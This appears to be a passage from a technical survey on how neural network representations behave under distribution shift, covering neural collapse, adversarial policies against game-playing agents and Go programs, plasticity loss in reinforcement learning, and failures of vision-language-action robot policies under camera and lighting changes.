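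Real layers rarely reduce the variance along a direction to exactly zero. The rank measure that Masarczyk and colleagues used leaves out any direction whose variance is less than a thousandth of the largest, or whose standard deviation is less than about 3% of the largest. Information may survive in these directions but be too faint for a normally trained probe to use. Retraining the late layers could amplify it, but a new readout alone may not.

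Both explanations involve the same training pressure. Whether a refitted readout can recover a distinction depends on whether that distinction helped with the original task, which also explains the middle case of cars and trucks. When an easy digit predicted every label, the network could reach low loss without learning the harder distinction, and the refitted readout recovered little of it.

### Neural collapse helps detection and harms transfer

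The compression in the tunnel resembles neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. Representations of each class cluster around a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. NC1, a standard metric, measures the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so a lower value means stronger collapse.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) measured neural collapse, the tight clustering of each class's features, at different layers of a 17-layer VGG trained on ImageNet-100. Layers with stronger collapse tended to be better for detecting unfamiliar pictures (a correlation of 0.77) and worse for classifying them with a new probe (−0.60). Tight clusters leave more empty space between classes, so an unfamiliar picture is more likely to fall outside all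 of them. They also lack the variation that a probe would need to tell unfamiliar classes apart.

The correlations alone do not show that collapse is the cause, because later layers are both more collapsed and closer to the output. Harun and colleagues therefore built networks with two parts designed to collapse to different degrees. The first part, the encoder, is penalised during training when its representations lie too close to their nearest neighbours. The second, the projector, consists of two layers with fixed weights that encourage collapse. The table shows results averaged over eight unfamiliar collections.

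| Network and part | NC1 | Probe error on new classes | Unfamiliar pictures accepted as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-17, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG-17, projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Small vision transformer, encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| Small vision transformer, projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

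The last column uses a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures. Using the encoder for transfer and the projector for detection avoids having to choose one set of features for both. But the best of these detectors still accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar pictures.

The new design reduced VGG-17's probe error on new classes from 49.5% to 41.9%. It reduced ResNet-18's error by only 1.7 points and did not noticeably improve the vision transformer. The VGG's improvement depended largely on replacing batch normalisation in the encoder with group normalisation. With batch normalisation, the new design's probe error was 52.0%, worse than the ordinary VGG-17's.

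The trade-off may not hold for a classifier trained on a single domain, such as chest X-rays, because such training can suppress the directions that a detector needs. Harun and colleagues tested only networks trained on the varied classes of ImageNet-100.

### Predicting failure from the training classes

If compression of the training classes harms transfer, measuring that compression could help predict poor transfer before the network is tested on unfamiliar images. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) varied how much training changed a network's features from their random initialization. Very strong feature learning on CIFAR-10 led to poor probe accuracy on CIFAR-100, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version did not follow the same pattern. In the networks that transferred poorly, the representations of each CIFAR-100 class were more spread out, which made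 the classes harder to separate.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tried to forecast such failures from the training classes alone. They treat the representations of one class as a cloud of points and ask how many dimensions a linear rule needs to separate the clouds. To find out, they project the clouds onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical number N is the smallest at which the clouds remain separable at least half the time:

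N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension of the clouds and R is their effective radius relative to their centres. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 when the clouds shrink to points. If P = 2, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, then D = 9 gives N = 10, and halving D halves N. A lower dimension therefore makes the training classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that a lower dimension also predicts worse performance on new classes.

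Chou and colleagues trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight penalties and random starting points. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training pictures and reached between 88% and 95% on test pictures. The researchers then fitted probes on CIFAR-100. Their poster gives the correlation between effective dimension and probe accuracy as 0.68 to 0.95, depending on the kind of network. The correlation between CIFAR-10 accuracy and probe accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.76. An abstract from the same line of work, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, reports the same relationship for features of the training pictures.

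The measure is useful only for comparing networks that have already learned their task about equally well. Networks with random weights also have a very high effective dimension, but they transfer badly.

Chou and colleagues then tested the method on published networks with two sets of ImageNet weights, an older version and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. For one of these networks, a RegNet, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered probe accuracy from 54.0% to 40.5% on car models and from 40.4% to 23.0% on aircraft. The newer weights also had a lower effective dimension (9.19, compared with 11.35), so the method correctly selected the older weights for both tasks.

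Across 14 networks and nine collections of new pictures, the forecasts were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time across all the networks examined. That gap overstates the method's strength, because the forecasts favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 networks, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The method's entire advantage over that rule came from one network, a WideResNet, for which it correctly favoured the newer weights in eight of nine comparisons. For the two largest vision transformers, it was right in only one of nine comparisons for one and four of nine for the other. The controlled experiments on CIFAR-10 are better evidence that the measure is informative.

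The forecasts do not extend to noise, blur and similar damage. For corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, Chou and colleagues found that ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one. This fits the training-pressure explanation, because a blurred cat still belongs to a training class and the compressed features may contain everything needed to recognise it.

### Whether broad pretraining preserves more

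Controlled experiments by Harun and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many varied classes should keep more of the information needed to recognize new ones. They checked this on eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Two were ResNet-50s, four were vision transformers and two were newer convolutional networks called ConvNeXts. Some had learned from class labels and others from the pictures alone. Most had no tunnel, and both ResNet-50s had a weak one. For most of these networks, a new readout therefore worked about as well on the last representation as on any earlier one.

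This is encouraging for the common practice of reusing pretrained networks, but it does not isolate the effect of broad data, because the eight networks also differed from the small CIFAR classifiers in resolution, augmentation and design. The training method matters too, since two versions of the same ImageNet-trained RegNet differed by 17 points on aircraft.

The absence of a tunnel shows only that the last layers lose little compared with earlier ones. A distinction that no layer makes easy to read does not affect the percentage retained. Reusing a broadly trained network may therefore avoid the late compression that Masarczyk and colleagues found but still leave too little information for a task such as telling similar aircraft apart.

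## Game-playing agents: unfamiliar opponents and learning that continues during a shift

A game-playing agent's actions help determine what it observes next, so one bad move can lead to a series of unfamiliar situations, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture does not change the next picture it receives. Researchers have trained opponents that beat strong agents in simulated contests and in Go by creating unfamiliar situations. Those agents had frozen weights, so they play as well as before once ordinary opponents return. In agents that keep learning, the damage can last, because training can make units inactive, reduce the rank of the representations and leave the agent unable to learn anything new.

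### How one bad action leads to another

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a video game, and its network turns it into a representation. A readout then assigns a probability or a value to each available action, and the agent uses these to choose an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward and the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule that links observations to actions, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the policy earns more total reward.

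Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, identify five parts of this loop that can change: the starting state, how states produce observations, how the agent's choices become actions, how actions change the state, and the reward. They argue that success under one change does not show that an agent can handle the others. In a two-player game, a new opponent alters how the agent's actions change the state, even though the rules stay the same.

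Suppose a simulated runner has a 1% chance of stumbling at each step, and a stumble puts its body in a posture it rarely met in training. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one stumble is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the chance of stumbling rises to 20% per step in an unfamiliar posture, more stumbles will soon follow, and each can make the posture stranger. An agent trained by trial and error has some protection, because it experiences the results of its own mistakes and can learn to recover from the common ones. It has less protection in situations that those mistakes never produce, and a hostile opponent can exploit these.

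### Opponents that win without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for such opponents in four games between simulated robots. Three used humanoid robots: a penalty shoot-out, a race in which a blocker tries to keep a runner from the finish line, and sumo wrestling. The fourth was sumo between four-legged robots. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

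The agents under attack, called victims, had already played 680 million to 1,360 million time steps against older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze the victims' weights and trained new opponents, called adversaries, against them for 20 million steps, rewarding the adversaries only for winning. The adversaries had no access to the victims' weights or activations.

In the race, the adversary won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. In humanoid sumo, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did.

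Further tests in the race help explain why the adversary succeeded. In some, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Runner | Blocker | Races the blocker won |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | Normal | 47% |
| Sees the blocker | Adversary | 86% |
| Sees the blocker | Random or motionless | Less than 1% |
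| Does not see the blocker | Normal | 78% |
| Does not see the blocker | Adversary | About 1% |

Hiding a normal blocker made the runner lose more often, but hiding the adversary made the runner win almost every race. The adversary followed the same policy whether or not the runner could see it, so it must have been winning through what the runner observed and not by physically blocking it. The failure came from the part of the input that described the opponent, and the runner's network could still control its body.

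The random and motionless blockers test whether any strange opponent would confuse the runner. They almost never won, either against the runner or in sumo. In the shoot-out, random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games, perhaps partly because a goalkeeper can win when the kicker misses. Gleave and colleagues conclude that most of the victims cope with unfamiliar observations, except those an attacker has optimised.

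To study the victims' features, the researchers recorded 128 activations at each of 20,000 time steps against a normal opponent. They fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions to these activations and used it to measure how likely new activations were. The victims' activations were least likely against adversaries, but only slightly more likely against a random opponent. In the race, the adversarial blocker usually won and the random one almost always lost, although both moved the runner's features far from normal. The outcome probably depends on which features change and how the readout uses them, as well as on how unfamiliar the activations are.

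An alarm based on this likelihood would therefore also go off for harmless opponents. In humanoid sumo, other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as a random opponent's. A low likelihood also does not show whether the features grew, shrank or lost dimensions, since any of these could cause it.

Adversaries won far less often in four-legged sumo, where they controlled 15 of the numbers in the victim's observation, than in humanoid sumo, where they controlled 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that an agent is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of its input. But two-legged robots are probably easier to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of controlling more inputs.

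Training the runner further against the adversary cut that adversary's win rate to about 10%. A new adversary then won at least as often as the first one had, but by tripping the runner rather than confusing it. The researchers see this as a sign that repeating this kind of training might remove the original weakness.

### Go programs and their defences

*Adversarial Policies* left open whether much stronger agents have similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested KataGo, a leading open-source program for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. The main adversary won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo but loses to amateur players. It wins because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attack also works on several other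 superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

KataGo does not rely on its network alone. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences at various amounts of search:

- KataGo's developer had made a small share of its practice games start from positions that contain the ring pattern.
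- The researchers trained an adversary and the defended program in turn for nine rounds.
- They built a new Go program that uses a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network.

The first two defences worked against the adversaries used in training, but new adversaries could still beat them. After practising on ring positions, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. The program trained in rounds quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits.

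| Defended program | New adversary | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, end of 2023 | Does not use rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Uses rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |

Training the separate adversary in the last row took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. The defences gave partial protection, since the nine-round program was harder to attack than the original KataGo when it searched more.

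The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself may never explore the positions where its way of judging groups fails. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, KataGo's developer notes that the attacks on the vision transformer and the separately trained attack on the nine-round program still rely on rings.

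Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs don't represent ring shapes as a feature. That would explain why each defence fails on slightly different rings, which people find no harder to handle. But the researchers inferred the missing feature from how the programs play. The activations might contain the shape in a form that the rest of the network doesn't use correctly, and a probe could help distinguish the two cases.

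### When familiar inputs return

All these victims had frozen weights during play, so the adversaries did not change their networks. Some of the simulated robots had a memory of earlier steps, which could prolong a disturbance within a game, and a runner that has fallen may never return to familiar observations. But an agent that returns to a familiar state with its memory cleared should perform as it did before.

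An agent that keeps learning during a shift may get worse against familiar opponents. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner only against the adversary, it forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this problem, but the normal blocker still won 57% of races, about ten percentage points more than before the retraining.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, distinguish such forgetting from loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn from new data. An agent that has only forgotten how to play an old opponent can relearn by practising against it again, but more practice may not help if the agent has also lost plasticity.

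A single average score over a whole test can hide these differences. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, recommend tracking an agent's returns over time and, where possible, comparing runs with and without the shift. Restoring the original conditions at the end of the test can show whether the damage lasts.

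### Units that stop responding

Many game-playing agents learn to predict Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. They train each prediction towards a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum is over the possible next actions a′, whose values come from a slightly older copy of the agent's network. As the agent learns, it plays differently and so sees different inputs, and its changing estimates also change its targets.

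Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what this does to individual units. They score each unit by its activity relative to the average for its layer:

score of unit i = (average |hᵢ| over inputs) / (average |h| over inputs and all units in the layer)

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose four units have average activations of 3, 2, 0.95 and 0.05. The layer's average is 1.5, so the last unit scores 0.05/1.5 = 0.033. It is dormant if τ is 0.1 but not if τ is 0.025. At τ = 0, a unit is dormant only if it outputs zero for every input. Such units add nothing to feature rank, so a layer of 512 units in which 400 always output zero has a feature rank of at most 112.

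The share of dormant units rose steadily while an algorithm called DQN learned to play Atari games. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues first trained an image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The number of dormant units fell over time when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when they shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, with a jump at each shuffle. They then trained game-playing agents on a fixed set of recorded games, so that the inputs no longer depended on the agent's play. Dormancy still rose with the usual training targets, which changed as the agent learned, but fell with fixed random targets.

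Sokar and colleagues conclude that changing targets are the main cause of dormancy and that changing inputs are not a major factor. Their results show that dormancy can rise even when the inputs don't change. But neither test changed the inputs while keeping the targets fixed, so the results don't rule out harm from changing inputs.

An experiment by Dohare and colleagues comes closer to that test. They trained a network on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, then rearranged the pixels of every picture in the same random way and trained it again, repeating this with new rearrangements for a total of 800 tasks. Accuracy rose over the early tasks and then fell steadily, even though each digit kept its label. Sharp changes to the inputs can therefore also damage learning, although each rearrangement changes which pixels indicate which digit.

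In the Atari agents, dormant units tended to stay dormant, and removing them during training did not affect the agents' scores. Dormant ReLU units would be expected to stay dormant, because a unit that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient, so training cannot change its incoming weights directly. Switching to leaky ReLU units, which still pass on a small gradient when their input is negative, reduced dormancy only slightly, so dormancy must have other causes too.

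Sokar and colleagues also trained two networks to imitate a good agent, one with many dormant units and one newly initialized. The new network kept improving, while the one with dormant units got worse. The networks differed in more than dormancy, so the researchers' repair method, ReDo, provides better evidence that dormancy matters. At regular intervals, ReDo gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, which hardly changes the network's output immediately. Across 17 Atari games, ReDo improved scores and prevented the collapse that otherwise occurred when agents trained more often on each piece of experience. Resetting random or highly active units instead made performance collapse.

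ReDo had a much smaller effect on rank. In one game, it raised the effective rank, measured here across many inputs, of the 512-unit last hidden layer from 449 to 471.

### Falling rank in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common algorithm for training agents, and developers also use it to train language models on human feedback. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes several training passes over it, and repeats. To avoid drastic changes, PPO uses a limit called clipping, which means it stops encouraging an action in a given state once that action's probability has changed by a set proportion.

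In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with five runs per setting. They measured feature rank in the last hidden layer, using a 99% threshold. Rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot settings (four tasks, each with two types of unit). Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. More training passes per batch made the collapse happen sooner, but it also happened with fewer passes if training ran long enough.

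In a collapsed agent, nearly all the units in the last hidden layer were silent, so the readout's output depended only on its biases. The agent gave its actions the same, nearly equal probabilities in every state, whereas classifiers that collapse during test-time adaptation become almost certain of one class. The faded features that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers also make the output depend on the biases, but only for unfamiliar pictures, while the collapsed agent fails even in states it once handled well.

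The feature norm could fail to show this decline. The values entering the last hidden layer's ReLU units kept growing, but the norm after the ReLU could stay stable because more and more units were outputting zero.

Moalla and colleagues tested plasticity by copying the agent at different stages and training each copy to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network. After the same amount of training, the remaining error rose sharply in copies taken around the time of the collapse. This loss of plasticity helps explain why the agents did not recover.

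Clipping should prevent such sudden damage, but it works poorly when rank is low. Suppose the representation has shrunk to one number, which is 1 in state X and 2 in state Y, and a readout without biases gives each of two actions a probability of 50% in both states. If clipping allows a rise of one fifth, the limit is 60%. Raising an action to 60% in X requires a gap of 0.405 between the two action scores. Y's representation is twice as large, so the same update creates a gap of 0.811 there and raises the action's probability to 69%, past the limit. If X and Y had perpendicular representations, such as (1, 0) and (0, 2), the update for X would leave Y unchanged.

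Measurements from the trained agents fit this account. Violations of the clipping limit became much larger when rank was very low, but the two were not significantly correlated while representations were still rich. Moalla and colleagues therefore claim a causal link mainly near the collapse. Their networks were all small and had no normalisation layers, so larger or normalised networks may behave differently.

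Their remedy penalizes changes to the values entering the last hidden layer's units, and in some versions those of earlier layers too. It raised rank, reduced the number of silent units and prevented collapse in the two Atari games where they examined it most closely. This supports their explanation, but the penalty also slows changes to the whole policy, which may help by itself.

### Long sequences of tasks

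Dohare and colleagues tested plasticity over much longer sequences. They trained a network to tell two ImageNet classes apart, then gave it a new pair, and continued for thousands of pairs of similar average difficulty. On early pairs the network reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th pair, its hidden layers added so little that it did only slightly better than a linear classifier on the raw pixels, and with some learning rates it did worse.

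They also used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and abruptly changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO performed well until the first change and then got worse with each one. With better training methods, performance fell at each change but recovered as the robot adapted, so continued learning does not have to cause lasting damage.

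Performance declined even without a sudden change in the environment. With constant friction, the average performance of standard PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant and its rank had fallen sharply. Unlike a classifier with a fixed training set, the robot changes its own inputs as its gait changes.

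L2 regularisation, one of the better methods, penalises large weights. It reduced the damage, but in the constant-friction test it kept the weights so small that the robot did not commit to good behaviour. Adding continual backpropagation worked better, and with the two methods combined the robot kept improving throughout the 50 million steps. Continual backpropagation estimates each unit's usefulness from its activation and the size of its outgoing weights, then replaces the least useful units at a very low rate. In one of the image experiments, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

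### Newer findings on causes and repairs

Dormant units, growing weights and falling rank often appear together, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them as separate mechanisms that do not always coincide. It also cites an experiment in which 100 early steps of excessive training harmed an agent for hundreds of thousands of later steps.

*SingularClip* (2026) describes two other mechanisms. Some training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients, which can point in the wrong direction after the task changes. Growing weights can also slow learning. If doubling all of a network's weights leaves its output unchanged, it also halves the gradient. The paper expresses this as an effective learning rate of α/‖θ‖, where α is the chosen learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights. If the weights keep growing, learning can eventually stall even when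 no unit is silent.

Because there are several possible causes, a repair that works for one algorithm may fail for another. *PRIME* (2026), a paper on controlling drones that provide emergency communications, cites evidence that several remedies developed for agents that reuse old experience do not work for PPO. It also criticises ReDo for judging units only by their activations, since a unit with weak activations but strong gradients may still be adapting. A newer method, ReSiN, resets a unit only if both its activation and its gradient are weak.

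*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes another alternative, the 2025 method ReGraMa, which uses gradients instead of activations to choose which units to reset. The paper itself attributes plasticity loss to decaying gradients. In games with several cooperating agents, *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) found that existing repair methods worked better when they selected units by its own measure of "stagnation" instead of by dormancy. Low activation may therefore be an imperfect sign that a unit needs repair.

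*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that plasticity loss was less of a problem when the environment changed gradually. Experiments with abrupt changes, such as shuffled labels, rearranged pixels and jumps in friction, may therefore overstate the damage from slow drift. But a stable environment is not enough to protect an agent, since the walking robot's performance also collapsed when the friction never changed.

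## Robot policies under camera, lighting and occlusion changes

A robot policy that works from camera images can complete almost every task in a simulator, then fail almost every one when the images change enough. Like a game-playing agent's, its actions affect its next input, so one bad movement can lead to others. Most studies of these failures record only what the arm does. The few that record activations have found that they can contain information about a coming failure, or about the object named in the instruction, even when the policy does the wrong thing.

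### From an image and an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", and outputs robot commands. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations of robot tasks.

OpenVLA, an openly available policy with 7 billion weights, passes the image through two vision encoders and converts their features into the input format of a language model. The language model then generates the movement as a series of tokens, much as it would generate words. π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, has a separate part called an action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a short sequence of movements. In both cases, the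 robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

Many researchers test these policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao et al., 2026) describes its four suites of ten tasks: Spatial varies where things are, Object varies which things the arm must handle, Goal varies what it must achieve, and Long contains tasks with several stages. One camera views the scene from outside and another sits on the arm's wrist. Each command is seven numbers that move and rotate the hand and open or close the gripper.

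LIBERO-Plus adds controlled changes to these tasks. According to *DIVA* (2026), it has 10,030 variants, each changing one of seven things: camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures, image noise, or the layout of objects. Under the standard protocol, the policy trains only on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations.

### Success under growing visual stress

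Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested four policies on the Spatial tasks at five levels of visual stress. They ran each policy 600 times per level, covering ten tasks, twenty starting arrangements and three wordings of the instruction.

| Level | Brightness multiplied by | Noise (standard deviation) | Shift in pixels | Square blocks |
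|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | None | None |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 10 | ±8, sideways | None |
| 2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 20 | ±16, both directions | One, 40 pixels wide |
| 3 | 0.45 to 1.6 | 35 | ±24, both directions | Two, 60 pixels wide |
| 4 | 0.3 to 1.9 | 55 | ±32, both directions | Three, 80 pixels wide |

The noise is on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, and the images are 224 or 256 pixels wide. The shift slides the picture without moving the camera, and whatever leaves at one edge reappears at the opposite edge.

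| Policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76% | 84% | 68% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 67% | 65% | 52% | 32% | 1% |
| UniVLA | 96% | 96% | 70% | 11% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 99% | 98% | 98% | 57% | 1% |

π0.5's success rate hardly changed up to level 2, then fell by 41 points at level 3 and almost to zero at level 4. Steep falls are unsurprising because errors compound over a run. Mild changes do not always hurt performance, since OpenVLA did better at level 1 than on unaltered images.

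Success rates also don't capture smaller changes in how the arm moves during successful runs. Lin and colleagues compared pairs of policies that had both succeeded from the same starting point, with and without visual stress. They aligned the two arms' paths in time and measured the distance between them. The median distance grew by 0.3 mm at level 1, 1.6 mm at level 2 and 7.6 mm at level 3.

The ranking of the policies changed too. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs several movements at once, was the worst of the four on unaltered images and the second best at level 3. This does not show that its features are more robust, because OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 also receive the wrist camera's image and measurements of the arm's position, which OpenVLA and UniVLA do not. The blocks also covered a smaller share of their images. At level 4, three non-overlapping blocks hide 29% of a 256-pixel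 image but 38% of a 224-pixel one.

### Why moving the camera is worse than changing the light

Each level in that study combines several changes, so the results cannot show which one caused the failures. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) applied six kinds of change separately, at three severities. At the highest severity, the lights could be four times as bright, or the camera could swing 28 degrees around the scene. UniVLA succeeded in 88.8% of runs under the lighting changes and 3.8% under the camera changes. The two severities are not strictly comparable, because each kind of change has its own scale.

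Other policies also do worse under changed cameras than under changed backgrounds. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports success rates on LIBERO-Plus of 98.3% under changed lighting, 93.3% under changed backgrounds and 69.7% under changed cameras. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 94.1% for backgrounds and 60.9% for cameras. When the arm started in a new position, however, the first policy's success rate was 66.0% and the second's was 96.2%, so policies do not all share the same strengths and weaknesses.

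*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* offers an explanation for the camera result. Most policies output movements in coordinates fixed to the robot's surroundings, so they must learn how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room. Suppose a policy has learned that an object at pixel column 100 is 10 cm from the robot's base and one at column 140 is 14 cm away. If the camera turns so that the nearer object appears at column 140, the arm will reach 4 cm too far. The features still locate the object correctly in the image. The failure is in the readout, which converts image position into movement, and brighter light does not disrupt that conversion.

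Training on more viewpoints helps substantially. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained with one camera position fell from 91.1% to 16.8% when the camera moved. Training on the same moments rendered from several viewpoints raised performance with the moved camera to 79.8%, and adding a training term that favours consistent actions across views raised it to 87.2%. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because such training can change the visual features as well as how the policy converts them into movements. A sharper test would freeze the features and retrain only the part that produces movements.

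### Several changes at once

A kitchen robot may face a moved camera, dim light and an unfamiliarly worded instruction on the same day. Success rates measured separately for each change do not determine how well it will handle all of them. If a policy succeeds in 75% of cases when each of two changes is tested alone, the share of cases that pass both tests can range from 50%, if no case fails both, to 75%, if the same cases fail both.

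Sawada and Kasahara tested each policy on 400 matched cases at each severity. Each case had a fixed starting arrangement and six fixed changes: to the camera, the lighting, the arm's starting position, the image quality, the accuracy with which the arm carries out commands, and the wording of the instruction. They applied each change alone and then all six together. In an "emergent failure", the policy succeeds under every change alone but fails under the combination. In a "compensated success", it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under the combination.

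For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity, 13.5% of cases were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. These nearly cancelled out, so almost the same share of cases succeeded under the combination as had survived all six tests, even though 27.25% of cases changed outcome. The largest share of changed outcomes for any policy was 34.5%, for VLA-JEPA.

Some of this may be chance. A policy that succeeded at random in 95% of runs, whatever happened to the images, would pass all six separate tests in only 74% of cases, and about 29% of cases would seem to change outcome under the combination. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for the three policies whose outputs involve random sampling and obtained similar rates, but purely random outcomes would also give similar rates. The OpenVLA-OFT results are better evidence because that policy does not sample. In repeat runs by Lin and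 colleagues, it followed exactly the same path every time. A small difference could still change whether a borderline run succeeds.

Sawada and Kasahara stress that 75% of VLA-JEPA's failures under the combination at the lowest severity were emergent, meaning they occurred in cases that had survived all six separate tests. But about 88% of all cases had survived those tests, so about 88% of failures would have been emergent if the tests predicted nothing. Cases that had failed at least one separate test failed the combination 27% of the time, compared with 11% for the others. The separate tests therefore helped predict failures under the combination, but they missed most of them.

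### A warning from OpenVLA's activations

Success rates cannot be used to predict which run is about to fail, so some researchers look for a warning inside the policy. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) froze a version of OpenVLA and ran it 20 times on each of five Long tasks. It succeeded in 57 of 100 runs on unaltered images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

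At every time step, they recorded the activations inside one of the language model's 32 blocks as it generated the last token of the movement. They then used simple rules to mark when each failed run went wrong, which was when the gripper closed near the wrong object, the arm dropped something, or the arm stopped getting closer to its target. If none of these rules applied, they counted the failure as occurring when time ran out. A linear probe had to pick out the 15 steps before that moment.

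They scored the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen pre-failure step scores higher than a randomly chosen step from elsewhere. Suppose two pre-failure steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other steps score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The pre-failure step scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

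On failed runs with the rectangle, the probe on layer 16 reached 0.972. For comparison, Mahato and Ren tried a warning that does not use activations. They shifted the image slightly several times and measured how much OpenVLA's chosen movements differed. This scored 0.496, no better than guessing, so a policy can evidently choose consistent movements even on a run that will fail.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because steps just before a failure are rare. If 30 of 1,000 steps precede a failure, an alarm that catches 27 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will go off about 75 times, about 48 of them falsely. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) accounts for this rarity. The layer-16 probe had an AUPRC of 0.352, where chance level is the share of steps that precede a failure.

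### How far the warning can be trusted

The probe scored 0.972 on a lenient test. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested it on separate runs, but both sets used the same tasks, starting arrangements and random seed, and OpenVLA chooses its movements without sampling. A test run might therefore be almost a copy of a fitting run, and the probe could succeed by matching the two. Mahato and Ren accordingly claim only that the steps are separable in hindsight, not that the probe can predict failures in new runs.

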